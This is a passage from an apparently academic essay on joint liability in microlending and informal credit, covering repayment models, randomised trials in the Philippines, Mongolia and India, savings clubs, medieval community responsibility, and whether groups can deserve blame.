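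The lender gains a payment in the third row and loses one in the second. The burden falls on whoever has the most to lose. A woman whose penalty is worth more than 240 may even pay for a partner who would have repaid an individual loan, because the partner knows she will cover the debt.

The five neighbours can end up in the situation shown in the second row. One has spent her loan on medical treatment, so each of the other four must pay 150. Suppose each of the four would lose the equivalent of 140 by defaulting. With individual loans, all four would pay their 120 and the lender would collect 480. With joint liability, the lender counts the whole group as in default unless it receives 600, so paying 120 no longer protects any of them. Each would lose 150 by paying and 140 by defaulting, so she pays nothing. Dividing the bill differently would not help, because the four together would give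 at most 560 to avoid default. The lender collects nothing, and four women who would have repaid their own loans default.

Kurniawan and colleagues list this among the pitfalls of group liability, but their loan-approval model records only one outcome per group, so it would not distinguish these four women from four who never meant to pay. The effect should be worst when many people fail to repay at once. Arnold and colleagues cite a study of Zimbabwe in which group loans were repaid better than individual loans in good years but worse after the drought of 1982–83.

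Social collateral can reverse the result. If a woman who causes her group to default also loses the equivalent of 20 in friendship and standing, she loses 160 by defaulting, so she pays the 150. In Besley and Coate's model, group lending secures repayment better than individual lending if these social sanctions are strong enough.

However, a higher repayment rate does not necessarily benefit borrowers. Arnold and colleagues find that borrowers can be better off with individual loans even when group loans have the higher repayment rate and could carry a lower interest rate, because a group default also penalises members who would have repaid an individual loan. In the model, these members' projects went fairly well, so their penalties are large.

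Ghatak and Guinnane also consider partners who pool their incomes and decide together what to repay. Joint liability does not change how such partners behave, because they cover each other's repayments when doing so benefits them as a pair, whether or not the lender requires it.

### Group size and contagion

The chance that a group repays depends on how many members it has and on how one member's failure affects the rest. In *Joint Liability Model with Adaptation to Climate Change* (2024), the group repays if at least one member succeeds, provided that member can pay everyone's debt. If each of *n* members succeeds independently with probability *p*, the group repays with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which rises with each added member. The model implies that less creditworthy borrowers will prefer larger groups. At the other extreme, one member's failure causes the whole group to default,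 so the group repays with probability *p*ⁿ, which falls with each added member.

Jasso-Fuentes, Quintos and Yang (2025), in *Group Survival Probability under Contagion in Microlending*, connect the two extremes. In their model a member who fails through her own bad luck brings down each of the others with probability *q*. With *q* = 0 one survivor is enough, and with *q* = 1 one failure is fatal. Their groups also have a leader whose default counts as the group's. Leaving her aside, the formula gives these chances of survival when each member succeeds with probability 0.6:

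| Chance that one failure brings down a given partner | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 78% | 75% |
| 1 | 36% | 8% | under 1% |

In the middle row, adding members at first helps by spreading the risk, but later hurts because each failure threatens more people. Jasso-Fuentes and colleagues prove that with any contagion, the chance of survival falls to zero as the group grows without limit. So there is a best size, which is more than one regular member whenever *q* is below one half.

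The limit can be a long way off. If members succeed nine times in ten and *q* is 0.1, a group needs several hundred members before it is more likely to collapse than to survive. But the model leaves out chains of contagion, in which a woman who defaults because of one partner causes another to default, and joint liability can easily produce these. The five neighbours owe 120 each if all can pay, 150 if one can't, 200 if two can't and 300 if three can't. A woman who could have paid 150 may be unable to pay 200, and her default raises the amount the remaining two owe to 300 each.

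Protter and Quintos (2021), in *Optimal Group Size in Microlending*, try to explain why the Grameen Bank settled on groups of five. They assume that one member's default puts the whole group in default, but also that each member's own risk of default falls as the group grows, because there is more land, money and peer pressure to draw on. Under one formula for that risk, 1/(*k* + ln *k*) for a group of *k*, the best size is 4.6, which rounds to five. But a group of ten does almost as well, with a 43 percent chance of avoiding default compared with 44 percent for a group of five. Other formulas they try put the best size anywhere from about 2 to about 500, and they leave the question of which one fits real borrowers to later work.

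Stiglitz has a different argument for small groups. In a large group, each member loses little from any one default and would rather someone else did the monitoring and took the resentment. For a fairness rule, it matters more that a lender can change a woman's chance of ending up in default without anyone in her group behaving worse, just by changing the group's size, as officials did when they merged groups in Kenya's Juhudi scheme.

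### What a contract reveals about moral beliefs

All of this behaviour, from choosing partners to covering their debts, makes sense for people who care only about their own prospects. A joint-liability contract is therefore weak evidence that borrowers hold the group morally responsible. Suppose 90 percent of villages with a strong belief in group responsibility would accept such a contract, and 80 percent of villages without that belief would too. If the two kinds of village are equally common, learning that a village accepted raises the probability that it holds the belief from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

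The belief may still be true even though the evidence for it is weak, and the models leave room for moral feeling. In Stiglitz's model, sanctions keep neighbours to their agreement, and in Besley and Coate's, they make a reluctant partner pay. Shunning a neighbour is unpleasant and can leave the person doing it worse off, but people may do it because they believe she wronged them.

*Enforcing Repayment* (Daripa 2015) also offers a self-interested explanation of the sanctions. In its model, the penalty is exclusion from an arrangement in which neighbours share their risks, and the fear of losing this insurance is enough to keep some people cooperating. Even if the anger is moral, it is directed at the woman who defaulted and involves no judgement about the group.

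A better test would be to see what people pay when there is no penalty for not paying, as when the lender is closing down and will never sue, lend again or tell anyone who paid. Suppose one of the five neighbours has defaulted and another is deciding how much to pay. If only penalties motivate her, she will pay nothing. If she pays 120, she evidently regards her own debt as binding. If she pays 150, she may regard the group's debt as hers, but she may also be sparing her partner trouble, returning an old favour or keeping a promise.

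The test can rule out some of these motives. If the lender has already forgiven the failed partner, paying the extra 30 does her no good, so kindness and favours no longer explain the payment. Promising is harder to rule out, because every signatory promised to cover the others. Observing a woman who joined after the loan and made no promise about it could help. If she still thinks she ought to contribute because "we" borrowed the money, she is treating the debt as the group's.

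Lenders can seldom remove every penalty for default, but they can change the size of one. A woman who only weighs costs will pay 150 if defaulting would cost her 160, but not if it would cost her 140. A woman who regards the debt as her own should respond much less to that difference, provided she has the money.

Arnold and colleagues report that in lending games where nobody can enforce repayment, players who trust other people more are also more likely to repay. This is some evidence against the view that people repay only because they fear penalties. The same result would be expected if people were willing to do their part as long as others did theirs, and such people need not think that a group can be guilty of anything.

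## Field experiments on group liability

If joint liability makes borrowers repay, default should rise when a lender drops it. Researchers in the Philippines and Mongolia tested this by choosing at random which borrowers would be jointly liable, and found no clear difference in repayment. In India, however, a lender that introduced joint liability saw far fewer missed instalments. The three lenders changed different things along with the liability rule, which explains much of the difference in their results.

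### Dropping joint liability in the Philippines

The Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank, lent to women through village centres that started with 15 to 30 members, divided into groups of five. If a woman missed a payment, her group had to cover it, and if the group could not, the whole centre had to. For *Group versus Individual Liability*, Giné and Karlan (2009) worked with the bank to drop this rule at about half of its 169 centres on the island of Leyte, chosen at random in three waves between August 2004 and May 2005. Members still met every week and paid in front of one another, and the size of a woman's next loan still depended on how she had repaid the last. The only other change was that the bank moved savings from group and centre accounts into members' own accounts.

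The bank's records cover the 3,285 women who were members when the trial began. The share of loans with an overdue balance 30 days after the final due date was 1.1 percentage points lower in converted centres than in the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.3 points lower to 2.2 points higher. The trial therefore rules out a large rise in default but not a small one. Default was rare to begin with, so even 2 extra points could be a large proportional increase. *Group Versus Individual Liability in the Philippines*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty, adds that default did not rise even on loans that women were still repaying when the rule changed.

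These women had joined under joint liability, so the comparison shows how the rule affected them after joining, through monitoring and pressure. It does not test Ghatak's theory that joint liability sorts safe borrowers from risky ones. Women who joined after the change were also no more likely to default, but they entered centres with well-established habits.

Dropping the rule did change how members treated one another. In a survey about a year later, members of converted centres knew less about who had missed payments and had become less likely to lend a fellow member money for her instalment. Joint liability had evidently produced some monitoring and help, but losing them did not noticeably affect repayment.

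One likely reason is that the bank had never enforced joint liability strictly. Loan officers used their discretion, and women in good standing already got new loans while others in their centre were in default. In Besley and Coate's model, by contrast, one unpaid loan puts every member in default. The trial removed a mild version of the rule, so we can't infer from it how removing a strict version would affect a group.

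Members seem to have welcomed the switch to individual liability. No group asked to keep joint liability, and the researchers typically saw groups clap at the announcement, although some may have been applauding the return of their savings. But some members apparently missed joint liability. Where competing lenders made group loans, existing Green Bank clients became more likely to borrow from them after the switch. Giné and Karlan suggest that these women valued the chance to share risk.

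Converted centres also attracted more new clients and grew larger. By May 2007, 26 of the 82 converted centres had closed, compared with 37 of the 87 others. New clients in converted centres reported less trouble making payments than new clients elsewhere. This evidence is statistically weak, but it suggests that reliable borrowers had been staying away because they expected to pay for others more often than others would pay for them. The average loan shrank, however, and J-PAL reports no change in the bank's overall profitability.

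The second trial took place in areas the bank was just entering. Giné and Karlan randomly assigned 124 villages to joint liability, individual liability, or joint liability for the first loan only. Repayment did not differ significantly among the three, but the bank opened centres in only 68 of the villages. It opened fewer where joint liability was absent or temporary, but the difference was statistically significant only where it was temporary. The researchers heard that in some villages the bank's officers were unwilling to lend without guarantors. If the officers avoided the riskiest villages, the comparison overstates how well individual liability worked.

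Officers also spent about 90 minutes more per week on repayment work for each individual-liability centre than for each joint-liability one. The bank may have kept default down by doing work that jointly liable neighbours would otherwise have done. If so, the rule did have an effect on the officers' working hours.

### Group loans without compulsory meetings

Green Bank's clients met every week under either rule, so the meetings alone might have kept repayment high. A trial in rural Mongolia had no compulsory meetings under either kind of loan. Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues (2011), in *Group Lending or Individual Lending*, signed up 1,148 women in 40 villages before anyone knew which loans would be offered, then assigned the villages by lot. XacBank, a large Mongolian lender, offered joint-liability loans in 15 villages, individual loans in 15, and no loans in the other 10 until the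 trial was over.

In the group villages, the women formed their own groups, elected leaders and signed a charter. Each group had to save 20 percent of the loan it wanted, and if the group did not repay in full, XacBank would stop lending to all its members. For individual borrowers, 91 percent of loans had collateral, worth nearly 90 percent of the loan on average. First loans averaged $411 for individual borrowers and $279 for group members.

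A year and a half later, food consumption was about 17 percent higher in group villages than in villages without loans, or roughly $19 more per household per month. In individual-loan villages it was only 2 percent higher, which could easily be chance. These averages include the many women who signed up but never borrowed. Women in group villages were also about 10 percentage points more likely to run their own business. *The Impacts of Microfinance* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2015), the published article, confirms the gains in food consumption and female entrepreneurship but finds no effect on household income.

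It is unclear why group loans helped more. The 2011 paper suggests that groups made their members more disciplined about investing the money, but the women's reports of how they used it don't fit this well. Among first-time borrowers, 67 percent of those with group loans and 66 percent of those with individual loans spent the money mainly on a business. For second loans, the share was 43 percent in the group-loan villages and 51 percent in the individual-loan villages.

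Another possible explanation is insurance, which the data on who took up these loans also suggested. In VoxDev's *By allowing risk sharing, joint-liability lending can foster entrepreneurship among microcredit borrowers*, three of the economists report that women with risky projects borrowed more in joint-liability villages than in individual-liability ones, without defaulting more. A woman who expects her partners to cover a bad month can afford to try a riskier business, which may explain the higher consumption.

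Attanasio and colleagues found no significant difference in default between group and individual loans, defining default as being at least 90 days late with an instalment. Their estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only 638 loans. By a rough calculation from their figures, if 5 percent of individual loans defaulted, the default rate for group loans could be anywhere from 2 to 24 percent. Most of the individual loans were also backed by collateral, so the result may mean that collateral prevents default about as well as group liability does.

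Group loans may also have changed how the women exchanged help with family and friends. In villages where women had been borrowing in groups for six months on average, they were 14 percentage points less likely to receive money or goods from family and 8 points less likely to give to friends. In individual-loan villages, such exchanges tended to increase with time. The researchers did not randomise how long each village had loans, so other differences between villages could be responsible. But if group loans did cause the pattern, making five women liable for one another's loans may weaken their ties to relatives and friends outside the group.

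### Introducing joint liability in India

Saath, a non-profit lender in the slums of Ahmedabad, stopped making individual loans in November 2007 and offered only group loans. Existing borrowers kept their individual loans until they had paid them off, so they switched at different times. In *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance*, Carpena, Cole and colleagues (2012) used this staggered change as a natural experiment, in which the lender's policy rather than a lottery determined who got which contract. In any month, they could compare borrowers who had switched with borrowers who were about to.

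Carpena and colleagues followed 276 borrowers who took loans under both individual and joint liability. The borrowers missed almost 20 percent of their monthly instalments under individual liability and 0.1 percent under joint liability. After allowing for differences between borrowers and between months, the researchers estimated that joint liability reduced missed instalments by 11.2 percentage points. Borrowers also became about 20 percentage points less likely to miss a compulsory savings deposit. Moving from one individual loan to another had brought no such improvement, so experience alone probably doesn't explain the change.

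Several other things changed at the same time. The interest rate rose from 18 to 24 percent, which should have made repayment harder. The average loan rose from about 10,000 to 18,000 rupees, which gave borrowers more reason to stay on good terms with Saath. Officers had visited each borrower at home, but now they usually collected from a group leader. The table compares this trial with the others.

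| Comparison | Contact with other borrowers | Who formed the groups | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leyte, existing centres | Weekly payment meetings under both rules | Members, while jointly liable | Group savings became individual savings |
| Philippines, new areas | Weekly payment meetings under both rules | Members, knowing the terms | Officers opened fewer centres without lasting joint liability and spent more time on individual-liability ones |
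| Mongolia | No compulsory meetings under either contract | Members in group villages; nobody elsewhere | Individual loans were larger and mostly had collateral |
| Ahmedabad | Home visits before; payment through a group leader after | Borrowers who chose to continue | Interest, loan size and instalments |

In Leyte, women who were released from joint liability still had to pay in front of their neighbours. In Ahmedabad, people who had paid an officer at their own door became both liable for their partners and answerable to a group leader. The improvement in Ahmedabad could come from either change or from both.

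Enforcement differed too. Saath's individual loans had required two guarantors, but Saath never took a guarantor's savings. Under the new system, if one member missed a payment, the officer called the whole group together and collected the money from the others. Green Bank, by contrast, gave up a guarantee that it had enforced only loosely. Repayment also had more room to improve in Ahmedabad, where borrowers had been missing one instalment in five.

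The borrowers in the Indian comparison had also accepted joint liability. Almost 80 percent of people who finished an individual loan and could have moved on to a group loan did not take one. Some may no longer have needed credit and others may have disliked the terms, but Saath's records do not show their reasons. The comparison therefore measures how joint liability affects people who are willing to accept it. In Leyte, by contrast, the bank changed the rule for whole centres at once.

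Saath's accounts also show only whether an instalment arrived, so a woman whose partner paid for her would presumably appear as having paid. Some of the improvement may therefore come from partners covering for one another, with individual members as short of money as before.

### Helping without being liable

Neighbours may cover one another's loan payments even when their contracts don't require it. *Group lending without joint liability* (de Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak, 2016) calls this implicit joint liability. In its model, each borrower has her own contract, which the lender renews if her loan is repaid. She also has a friend in the village, and the two can agree to cover each other's payments. Either would risk the friendship by breaking the agreement.

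Such an agreement can be more flexible than a joint-liability contract. Under joint liability, as in Besley and Coate's model, a woman who can pay her own debt but not her friend's may as well default. With an individual contract, she pays her own debt and stays in good standing. If she can afford both debts, the friendship gives her a reason to pay them.

The five neighbours illustrate this. As before, each owes 120, and each healthy one would pay up to 140 to avoid default. Suppose refusing to help a sick partner would also cost her something in friendship and standing. The lender would then collect the following amounts:

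| Cost of refusing to help | One ill, joint liability | One ill, individual loans | Two ill, joint liability | Two ill, individual loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 480 | 0 | 360 |
| 20 | 600 | 480 | 0 | 360 |
| 35 | 600 | 600 | 0 | 360 |

When one woman is ill, joint liability requires each of the others to pay 150. They pay only if defaulting would cost them more, as it does in the second and third rows. With individual loans, each woman owes only her own 120, and helping costs her another 30. She helps only in the last row, where refusing would cost her 35. When two are ill, joint liability requires 200 from each of the remaining three, which is too much in every row. With individual loans, each of the three still pays her own 120.

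Individual loans do better where ties between borrowers are weak, joint liability can do better where ties are moderately strong, and individual loans can do better where ties are strong. De Quidt and colleagues find the same pattern in borrowers' well-being. In their simulations, when a friendship is worth 10 percent of the loan, borrowers are 32 percent worse off under implicit joint liability than under contractual joint liability. When it is worth 50 percent, they are 5 percent worse off under contractual joint liability than under implicit. Joint liability loses its advantage if borrowers' incomes tend to fall together, as they would in a drought.

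The theory might explain why repayment held up in Leyte. De Quidt and colleagues point out that after the conversion, women with strong ties repaid better and women with weak ties repaid worse, which left the average change at about zero. But Giné and Karlan found this difference only when they measured how well members knew one another, for example whether they were relatives or childhood friends. They did not find it for measures of trust, which included whether members had already lent to each other or helped with payments. Loans between members to cover instalments also became less common once joint liability ended. We would expect neither result if members had simply gone on insuring one another. It seems at least as plausible that well-connected women paid because they did not want to be seen defaulting.

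Better evidence of mutual insurance comes from Kolkata, where nobody was jointly liable. Feigenberg, Field and Pande (2013), in *The Economic Returns to Social Interaction*, studied 100 groups of first-time borrowers from an Indian lender, Village Financial Services. Loan officers formed the groups, usually of ten women who lived near one another. Only 7 percent of members described their relationship with other members as friendship, and 8 percent as family. Each woman borrowed 4,000 rupees. Thirty groups were randomly assigned to meet weekly and pay in 44 instalments, and 38 to meet monthly and pay in 11.

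For the next loan, all of the women had the same meeting schedule. Those who had met weekly during the first loan defaulted on the second at about a third of the rate of those who had met monthly, a difference of 5.2 percentage points. More than a year after the first loan ended, they were also seeing one another 37 percent more often outside meetings, although most pairs were no longer in the same loan group.

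Weekly payment might have reduced default by teaching better habits. To test this, Feigenberg and colleagues had the other 32 groups meet weekly but pay monthly. Many of these groups skipped meetings, and those that kept meeting might have been better borrowers anyway. The researchers therefore relied on variation in rainfall, because officers cancelled more of these meetings on days of heavy rain, regardless of how diligent the group was. Meeting more often still reduced default by about the same amount, so the meetings themselves seem to have mattered.

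The researchers also ran a lottery to see whether the women would share risks. Each woman began with a 1 in 11 chance of winning a shop voucher and could give extra tickets to members of her first loan group. Giving one ticket raised the total to twelve, which cut her own chance from about 9 to 8 percent but raised the chance that she or the recipient would win to 17 percent. This is worthwhile if the winner shares the prize. Women from weekly groups were 32 percent more likely than women from monthly groups to give a member a ticket when the prize was easy to divide, and 16 percent more likely when it was not. Pure generosity should not depend on whether the prize can be divided, so at least part of the difference looks like a willingness to pool risk.

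The researchers could not tell from the lottery who covered whose instalments, nor could they separate mutual insurance from closer monitoring or fear of disapproval. But the meetings clearly built ties among women who had not chosen one another. A later trial, *Do Group Dynamics Influence Social Capital Gains Among Microfinance Clients*, found that weekly schedules increased social contact by 0.59 standard deviations compared with monthly ones, and by nearly as much in groups that had already completed a full loan together. The effects take time to appear. According to J-PAL's *Microfinance to Increase Social Capital and Female Empowerment in India*, earlier findings had suggested lenders could save money by meeting monthly, but the case for weekly schedules rests on results from beyond a single loan.

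Better repayment doesn't mean borrowers are better off, since meetings take up their time. De Quidt and colleagues note that if women can already arrange to meet when it suits them, making them meet more often cannot improve their welfare, even if it makes them insure one another more.

### What repayment shows about responsibility

Borrowers in Leyte kept repaying after joint liability ended, so the group clause in their contracts was not what made most of them repay. They may have repaid because of their ties to one another and because they wanted to borrow again. On this reading, each woman owed her own debt and repaid it in front of people whose opinion she cared about. A fairness rule for these loans would then take the individual borrower as its unit, while recognising that defaulting would hurt her standing with the group as well as her record with the bank.

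The Kolkata experiment is harder to classify because the contracts made each woman liable only for herself, yet at every meeting the women took an oath that encouraged responsibility as a group. The unit would be the individual if judged by the contracts alone, but might be the group if judged by the meetings. The oath may have expressed what the women believed, or it may have been a formality before the officer marked their passbooks.

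In Ahmedabad, several loan officers told Carpena and colleagues that "collective responsibility" within groups made collection easier. Saath advised more bluntly in its operations manual that peer pressure "must be executed properly in favor of the organization". Because the phrase "collective responsibility" comes from the people collecting the money, it is poor evidence of what borrowers thought they owed one another, though the groups could still have had a real sense of shared responsibility.

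Default rates, like other payment data, cannot show what borrowers think is fair. A rate of zero is compatible with any reason the four neighbours might have had for paying extra. If the rate is high, the four might still firmly believe that they should cover their partner but not have another 30 each.

Default rates also leave out people who refused to borrow on the terms offered. If everyone who objects to repaying a neighbour's loan avoids group loans, the remaining borrowers may repay almost perfectly, and the lender may wrongly conclude that the whole community accepts group liability. An AI model trained on the lender's records would have the same problem, however accurately it predicted repayment.

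It would be more informative to ask a woman who has covered her partner's instalment whether the partner now owes her 30, owes her thanks, or owes her nothing because the money was "ours" to repay.

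## Relational accountability in informal credit

What a borrower owes a partner who covered her instalment depends partly on their earlier relationship. A sister, an old friend and a stranger from the same loan group might expect different things and accept different reasons for not getting them. Relational accountability means that a person answers to particular people for their conduct because of their relationship with those people. It has four features: whom they answer to, what they answer for, which excuses count, and who may accept those excuses. The sick borrower in Leer, for example, answered to his credit cooperative for repaying on time, and the cooperative accepted his excuse.

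Joint liability determines only who must pay if a borrower doesn't, and a lender can impose it on strangers, as officials did in Kenya's Juhudi scheme. It doesn't determine whether those who pay should resent her, forgive her or expect their money back. Relational accountability can also exist without joint liability. A man who borrows from his cousin may be the only person liable for the loan and still have to explain himself to the whole family. Indigenous scholars writing about research methods use the same phrase differently, for a researcher's responsibilities to the communities she works with.

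### The first turn in a savings club

Ten women each pay 10 a week into a pot, and each week a different woman takes the whole 100. After ten weeks everyone has paid in 100 and taken out 100, and they may start again. Economists call this a rotating savings and credit association.

*The economics of rotating savings and credit associations* (Besley, Coate and Loury, 1993) explains why these clubs appeal to people who are saving for something they can't buy in parts. Suppose ten women each want a sewing machine that costs 100, and each can save 10 a week. Alone, each would wait ten weeks. If they pool their savings in a club, one of them can buy a machine each week. The average wait falls to five and a half weeks, and the last woman waits no longer than she would have alone.

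In a savings club where ten women each pay in 10 a week and take turns collecting the pot of 100, the first woman to collect owes the others 90. If she never comes back, each of the other nine loses 10. The club could threaten to shut her out of all future savings clubs, but *Enforcement in Informal Saving Groups* (Anderson, Baland and Moene, 2009) proves that this threat is never enough by itself. If the club repeats in the same order and she stays, she pays 10 a week from week 2 and collects her next pot in week 11. If she leaves and saves 10 a week at home, she also has 100 in week 11 and can vary the amount she saves. If the club draws lots for each new round, leaving is even more attractive, because her next turn could come as late as week 20.

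A deposit would not keep her in the club either. A club with a fixed order would have to hold the deposit for as long as the club existed, so she would consider the money lost whether she stayed or left.

The club therefore needs some penalty from outside the scheme. Besley and colleagues assume one, such as loss of face or the discomfort of meeting the other members every day. Anderson and colleagues describe what clubs do in Kibera, a Nairobi slum where 57 percent of surveyed households had a member in a savings club. When a member misses payments, the others usually try to find out why before they punish her. They visit her home or send a warning letter, and if her answer does not satisfy them, they may take her belongings. One group took a radio from a member who had left with the pot. A chairman reminded his members of a deadly Kikuyu curse that could fall on anyone who squandered other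 people's money. About 10 percent of the 374 clubs had expelled someone.

The inquiry matters because members often miss payments without meaning to cheat. One respondent thought clubs failed more often because members ran out of money than because they cheated. But the same person said cheats usually join a club, claim an emergency to ask for the first or second turn, and then disappear. Members therefore have to know the woman asking for an early turn to tell whether her emergency is real.

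Clubs can also use the order of turns to discourage members from leaving. Anderson and colleagues calculate that in a typical club of 17 members, ten would gain from drawing lots again before each round. Yet 71 percent of the Kibera clubs kept a fixed order, which gives the first woman more reason to stay because she knows she will be first again. The clubs that redrew lots tended to have members whom neighbours could more easily punish. In these clubs, 47 percent of members owned their homes, compared with 10 percent in fixed-order clubs. The economists offer this as an illustration rather than a test, since owning a home makes it harder to run away but also protects a person from pressure by a landlord.

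Surveys of existing clubs overstate how stable these arrangements are, because they miss the clubs that have collapsed. *Enforcement Problems in ROSCAs* (McNabb, LeMay-Boucher and Bonan, 2019) followed 97 clubs in two poor areas of Cotonou, Benin, from 2004 to 2006. In 33 of them someone missed at least one payment, and 23 of those clubs collapsed as a result. Of the 16 clubs that had survived missed payments before, 7 survived again, compared with 3 of the 17 that faced them for the first time.

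When a member missed a payment, some of the Cotonou clubs imposed fines or seized property, and others gave the member time to pay. Under one rule, a woman whose pot was short because another member hadn't paid could withhold her own contribution when that member's turn came. This rule treats the missed payment as a matter between two members rather than an offence against the club.

Clubs that assigned turns by need had fewer problems than those that drew lots, and clubs founded among relatives had fewer than those founded among friends or colleagues. McNabb and colleagues warn that these are only correlations. They also report that 60 percent of members preferred a late turn because the club forced them to save, though members can still be tempted to take the first pot and leave.

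### Debts that change with the harvest

Savings clubs fix what each member owes and then consider members' reasons for not paying. In the four Nigerian villages that Udry (1990) surveyed for *Credit Markets in Northern Nigeria*, a misfortune to either the borrower or the lender changed what the borrower owed. This works only if each can find out how the other has fared. Udry found that information flowed so freely in these villages that gaps in what lenders and borrowers knew about each other were unimportant.

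A fixed definition of default can misclassify repayments when the amount owed depends on how both parties fare. Suppose a farmer borrows 100, and both sides understand that he will return 110 after an ordinary season, 80 if his own crop fails, and 130 if the lender's does. A bank would record only that he owes 110. If his crop fails and he pays 80, the bank would record a default, although he has paid everything he owed. If the lender's crop fails and the farmer pays 110, the bank would record full repayment, although he still owes 20 and the lender has a legitimate grievance.

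The loan-approval model of Kurniawan and colleagues uses this kind of fixed definition. A programmer could replace the fixed sum with a formula that depends on both harvests. It would be harder to find out what the formula should be, for instance how much the villagers would reduce the debt of a farmer who had neglected his field. The programmer would also need to know how the lender's season had gone, which a record of the borrower's payments doesn't include.

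In the example, the farmer who pays 80 needs no excuse, because he owed less to begin with. An excuse is for someone who has failed to meet an obligation, like the borrower in Leer who needed more time. A credit record that marked the farmer "in default, excused" would be kinder than one that marked him "in default", but it would still be wrong.

Default still has a meaning in these villages. One of the two models that Udry fitted to the loans allows for it, and a farmer who has a good harvest and pays nothing has plainly broken his word. The loan payments that varied with luck were large, but Udry found that they fell short of fully efficient risk pooling.

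### Towns that answered for their merchants

Medieval merchants often lent to people they would never see again. The economic historian Avner Greif argues in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis* that what he calls the community responsibility system made this possible. Under it, a merchant could lose his goods because of a fellow townsman's debt.

If a merchant from Pisa failed to repay a Florentine, the Florentine could complain to a court at home. If the judges believed him, they could impound the goods of any Pisans in Florence and ask Pisa for compensation. Pisa could pay and recover the money from the debtor. If it refused, the Florentines kept the goods and trade between the two towns stopped for a time.

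The system let a lender rely on the borrower's town as well as the borrower. An old merchant on his last journey had little reason to repay a foreigner, but his town would go on trading after he retired. Its judges favoured their own merchants, so they had to punish one who cheated abroad, because the others could lose their goods and their market there.

In Greif's model, the debtor's own court fines him enough to cover the debt and everyone's expenses. With a debt of 110, a complaint that costs the creditor 2, and two courts that each spend 3 checking the facts, the fine is 118, so cheating leaves him 8 worse off than paying.

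Town charters and treaties show that these rules were widespread. By 1256, towns with 65 percent of England's urban population had charters that allowed them to seize goods in this way, and 33 of Florence's 44 surviving commercial treaties from before 1300 mention the practice. Towns also used the power, and Greif counts 36 cases of dispute, confiscation or halted trade in Florence between 1280 and 1298. Students in Bologna asked for immunity as early as 1155. It is less certain how much lending depended on the system. Greif infers this partly from how well his model explains the organisation of medieval trade, and he accepts that the importance of other institutions has not yet been established.

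An innocent merchant who lost his goods could often recover the loss from the person at fault. The charters of Pontefract, Leeds and Great Yarmouth required the defaulter to compensate the merchant or lose his own property and be expelled from the town. The merchant was liable to the foreigner, but his neighbours knew who was to blame.

Under this system, merchants could be held liable for debts they had not incurred, but they could defend themselves by showing that the debtor did not belong to their community. The arrangement worked while towns were small. As towns grew, people living nearby could pass as townsmen, borrow and vanish, and merchants could disown a neighbour. At the St Ives fair in 1275, some Leicester merchants facing a claim over Thomas Coventry's debt swore that he had never belonged to their community. Coventry turned up soon afterwards and admitted that he came from Leicester.

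Rich merchants turned against the system too. They could borrow on their own reputations, so they gained little from it, and they had the most goods abroad for a foreign court to seize. When such merchants took control of Florence in the later thirteenth century, they signed a series of treaties to move away from it. England's Statute of Westminster abolished it for debts in 1275, but according to a later statute, merchants had become poor because they had no quick way to recover what they had lent. Practice changed slowly, and 35 percent of the London mayor's letters on economic matters from the 1360s still refer to the old methods.

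Nobody had asked merchants to consent to collective liability, but Feinberg's conditions for it still fit a small trading town fairly well, because its merchants shared an interest, knew the rule and had a court that could discipline the debtor. The conditions fit a large town much less well, since a merchant there might share little with the debtor beyond living in the same place.

### Pressure to share with relatives

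The ties that make credit possible can also be expensive for the people in them. Jakiela and Ozier (2016), in *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?*, measured this cost with an investment game in rural Kenyan villages. They invited every household in each village to send members, and 80.1 percent of the people they surveyed beforehand took part.

In an experiment by the economists Jakiela and Ozier, players received money to invest, and the economists chose at random whether others could see the returns. A woman who had received a large sum could invest so that she appeared to have received a small one, but she would earn less on average. Women did this when others could see their returns, and the effect was largest among women with relatives at the session. The economists estimate that women expected to lose more than 4 percent of any income that others could see.

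These women would not necessarily be better off without their relatives' claims. Someone who has just had good luck always has a reason to avoid sharing it, even under an arrangement she would have accepted beforehand. The first woman to receive the pot in the savings club is in the same position. But the women in the game gave up income that nobody else received, so the pressure to share wasted money as well as redistributing it. Outside the game, a woman might turn down a profitable business because its success would be too visible to her relatives.

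A woman's obligation to a savings club can protect her from pressure at home. Anderson and Baland studied the Nairobi clubs in *The Economics of Roscas and Intra-Household Resource Allocation* and found that most members were women, particularly those who lived with a partner and had their own income. They argue that a wife joins to protect her savings from her husband, who wants to spend the money now. If she owes the club 10 on Friday, she has a reason to refuse him, and neighbours will come to the door if she doesn't pay. The threat of their disapproval is a burden, but it is also the reason she joined. A rule meant to protect her by weakening the club's hold on her might make her savings less safe.

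### Shared cost, blame and desert

These practices all make one person's conduct or luck matter to others, but they differ in who bears the cost and whom people have reason to blame.

| Practice | Who bears the cost | Who may be to blame | Does the group deserve anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings club | Members still waiting for a pot when someone leaves | The woman who left; the club, if it punishes someone unfairly | No sign of it |
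| Loans in northern Nigeria | Borrower and lender, who share misfortune | Nobody for bad luck; a borrower who could pay and didn't | No |
| Medieval towns | A townsman at first, then the debtor if the town can make him pay | The debtor; the town, if its court protects him | Doubtful |
| Sharing with relatives | Whoever has visible income | A woman who hides money, in her relatives' eyes | Unclear |

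The Nigerian loans are the clearest case of shared cost. The savings clubs do judge what members deserve, but they judge each member individually. One Kibera club gave late turns to members with poor attendance, and nobody thought those members' friends deserved late turns too.

Collective blame is most plausible for the medieval towns. A town with a court could weigh evidence, judge whether a foreigner's complaint was fair and act on that judgment, so it plausibly meets List's conditions for a responsible group. When a merchant cheated, his town was liable but not to blame, unless its judges knew he had cheated and protected him. A rule of 1260 at the Champagne fairs, the largest in Europe, drew this distinction. The fair authorities could exclude a defaulter, but they excluded his compatriots only if his home authorities failed to make him pay.

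Even so, the seizures and trade bans don't look like judgements of what a town deserved. Two honest courts could disagree about whether a debtor had paid, and a treaty of 1214 between Pisa and Florence provided for retaliation whenever the judges could not settle a dispute. A town whose judges had made an honest mistake would hardly have deserved to lose its trade. Greif's explanation is that each court would have had a reason to lie if there were no penalty for disagreeing.

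The relatives in Kenya may have had a stronger idea of the group, in which one member's good luck belongs to the whole family. If so, the family has a claim on a woman's winnings, and if she hides them she is keeping something that isn't hers. But relatives who merely ask for help, and are hard to refuse, could cost her the same 4 percent.

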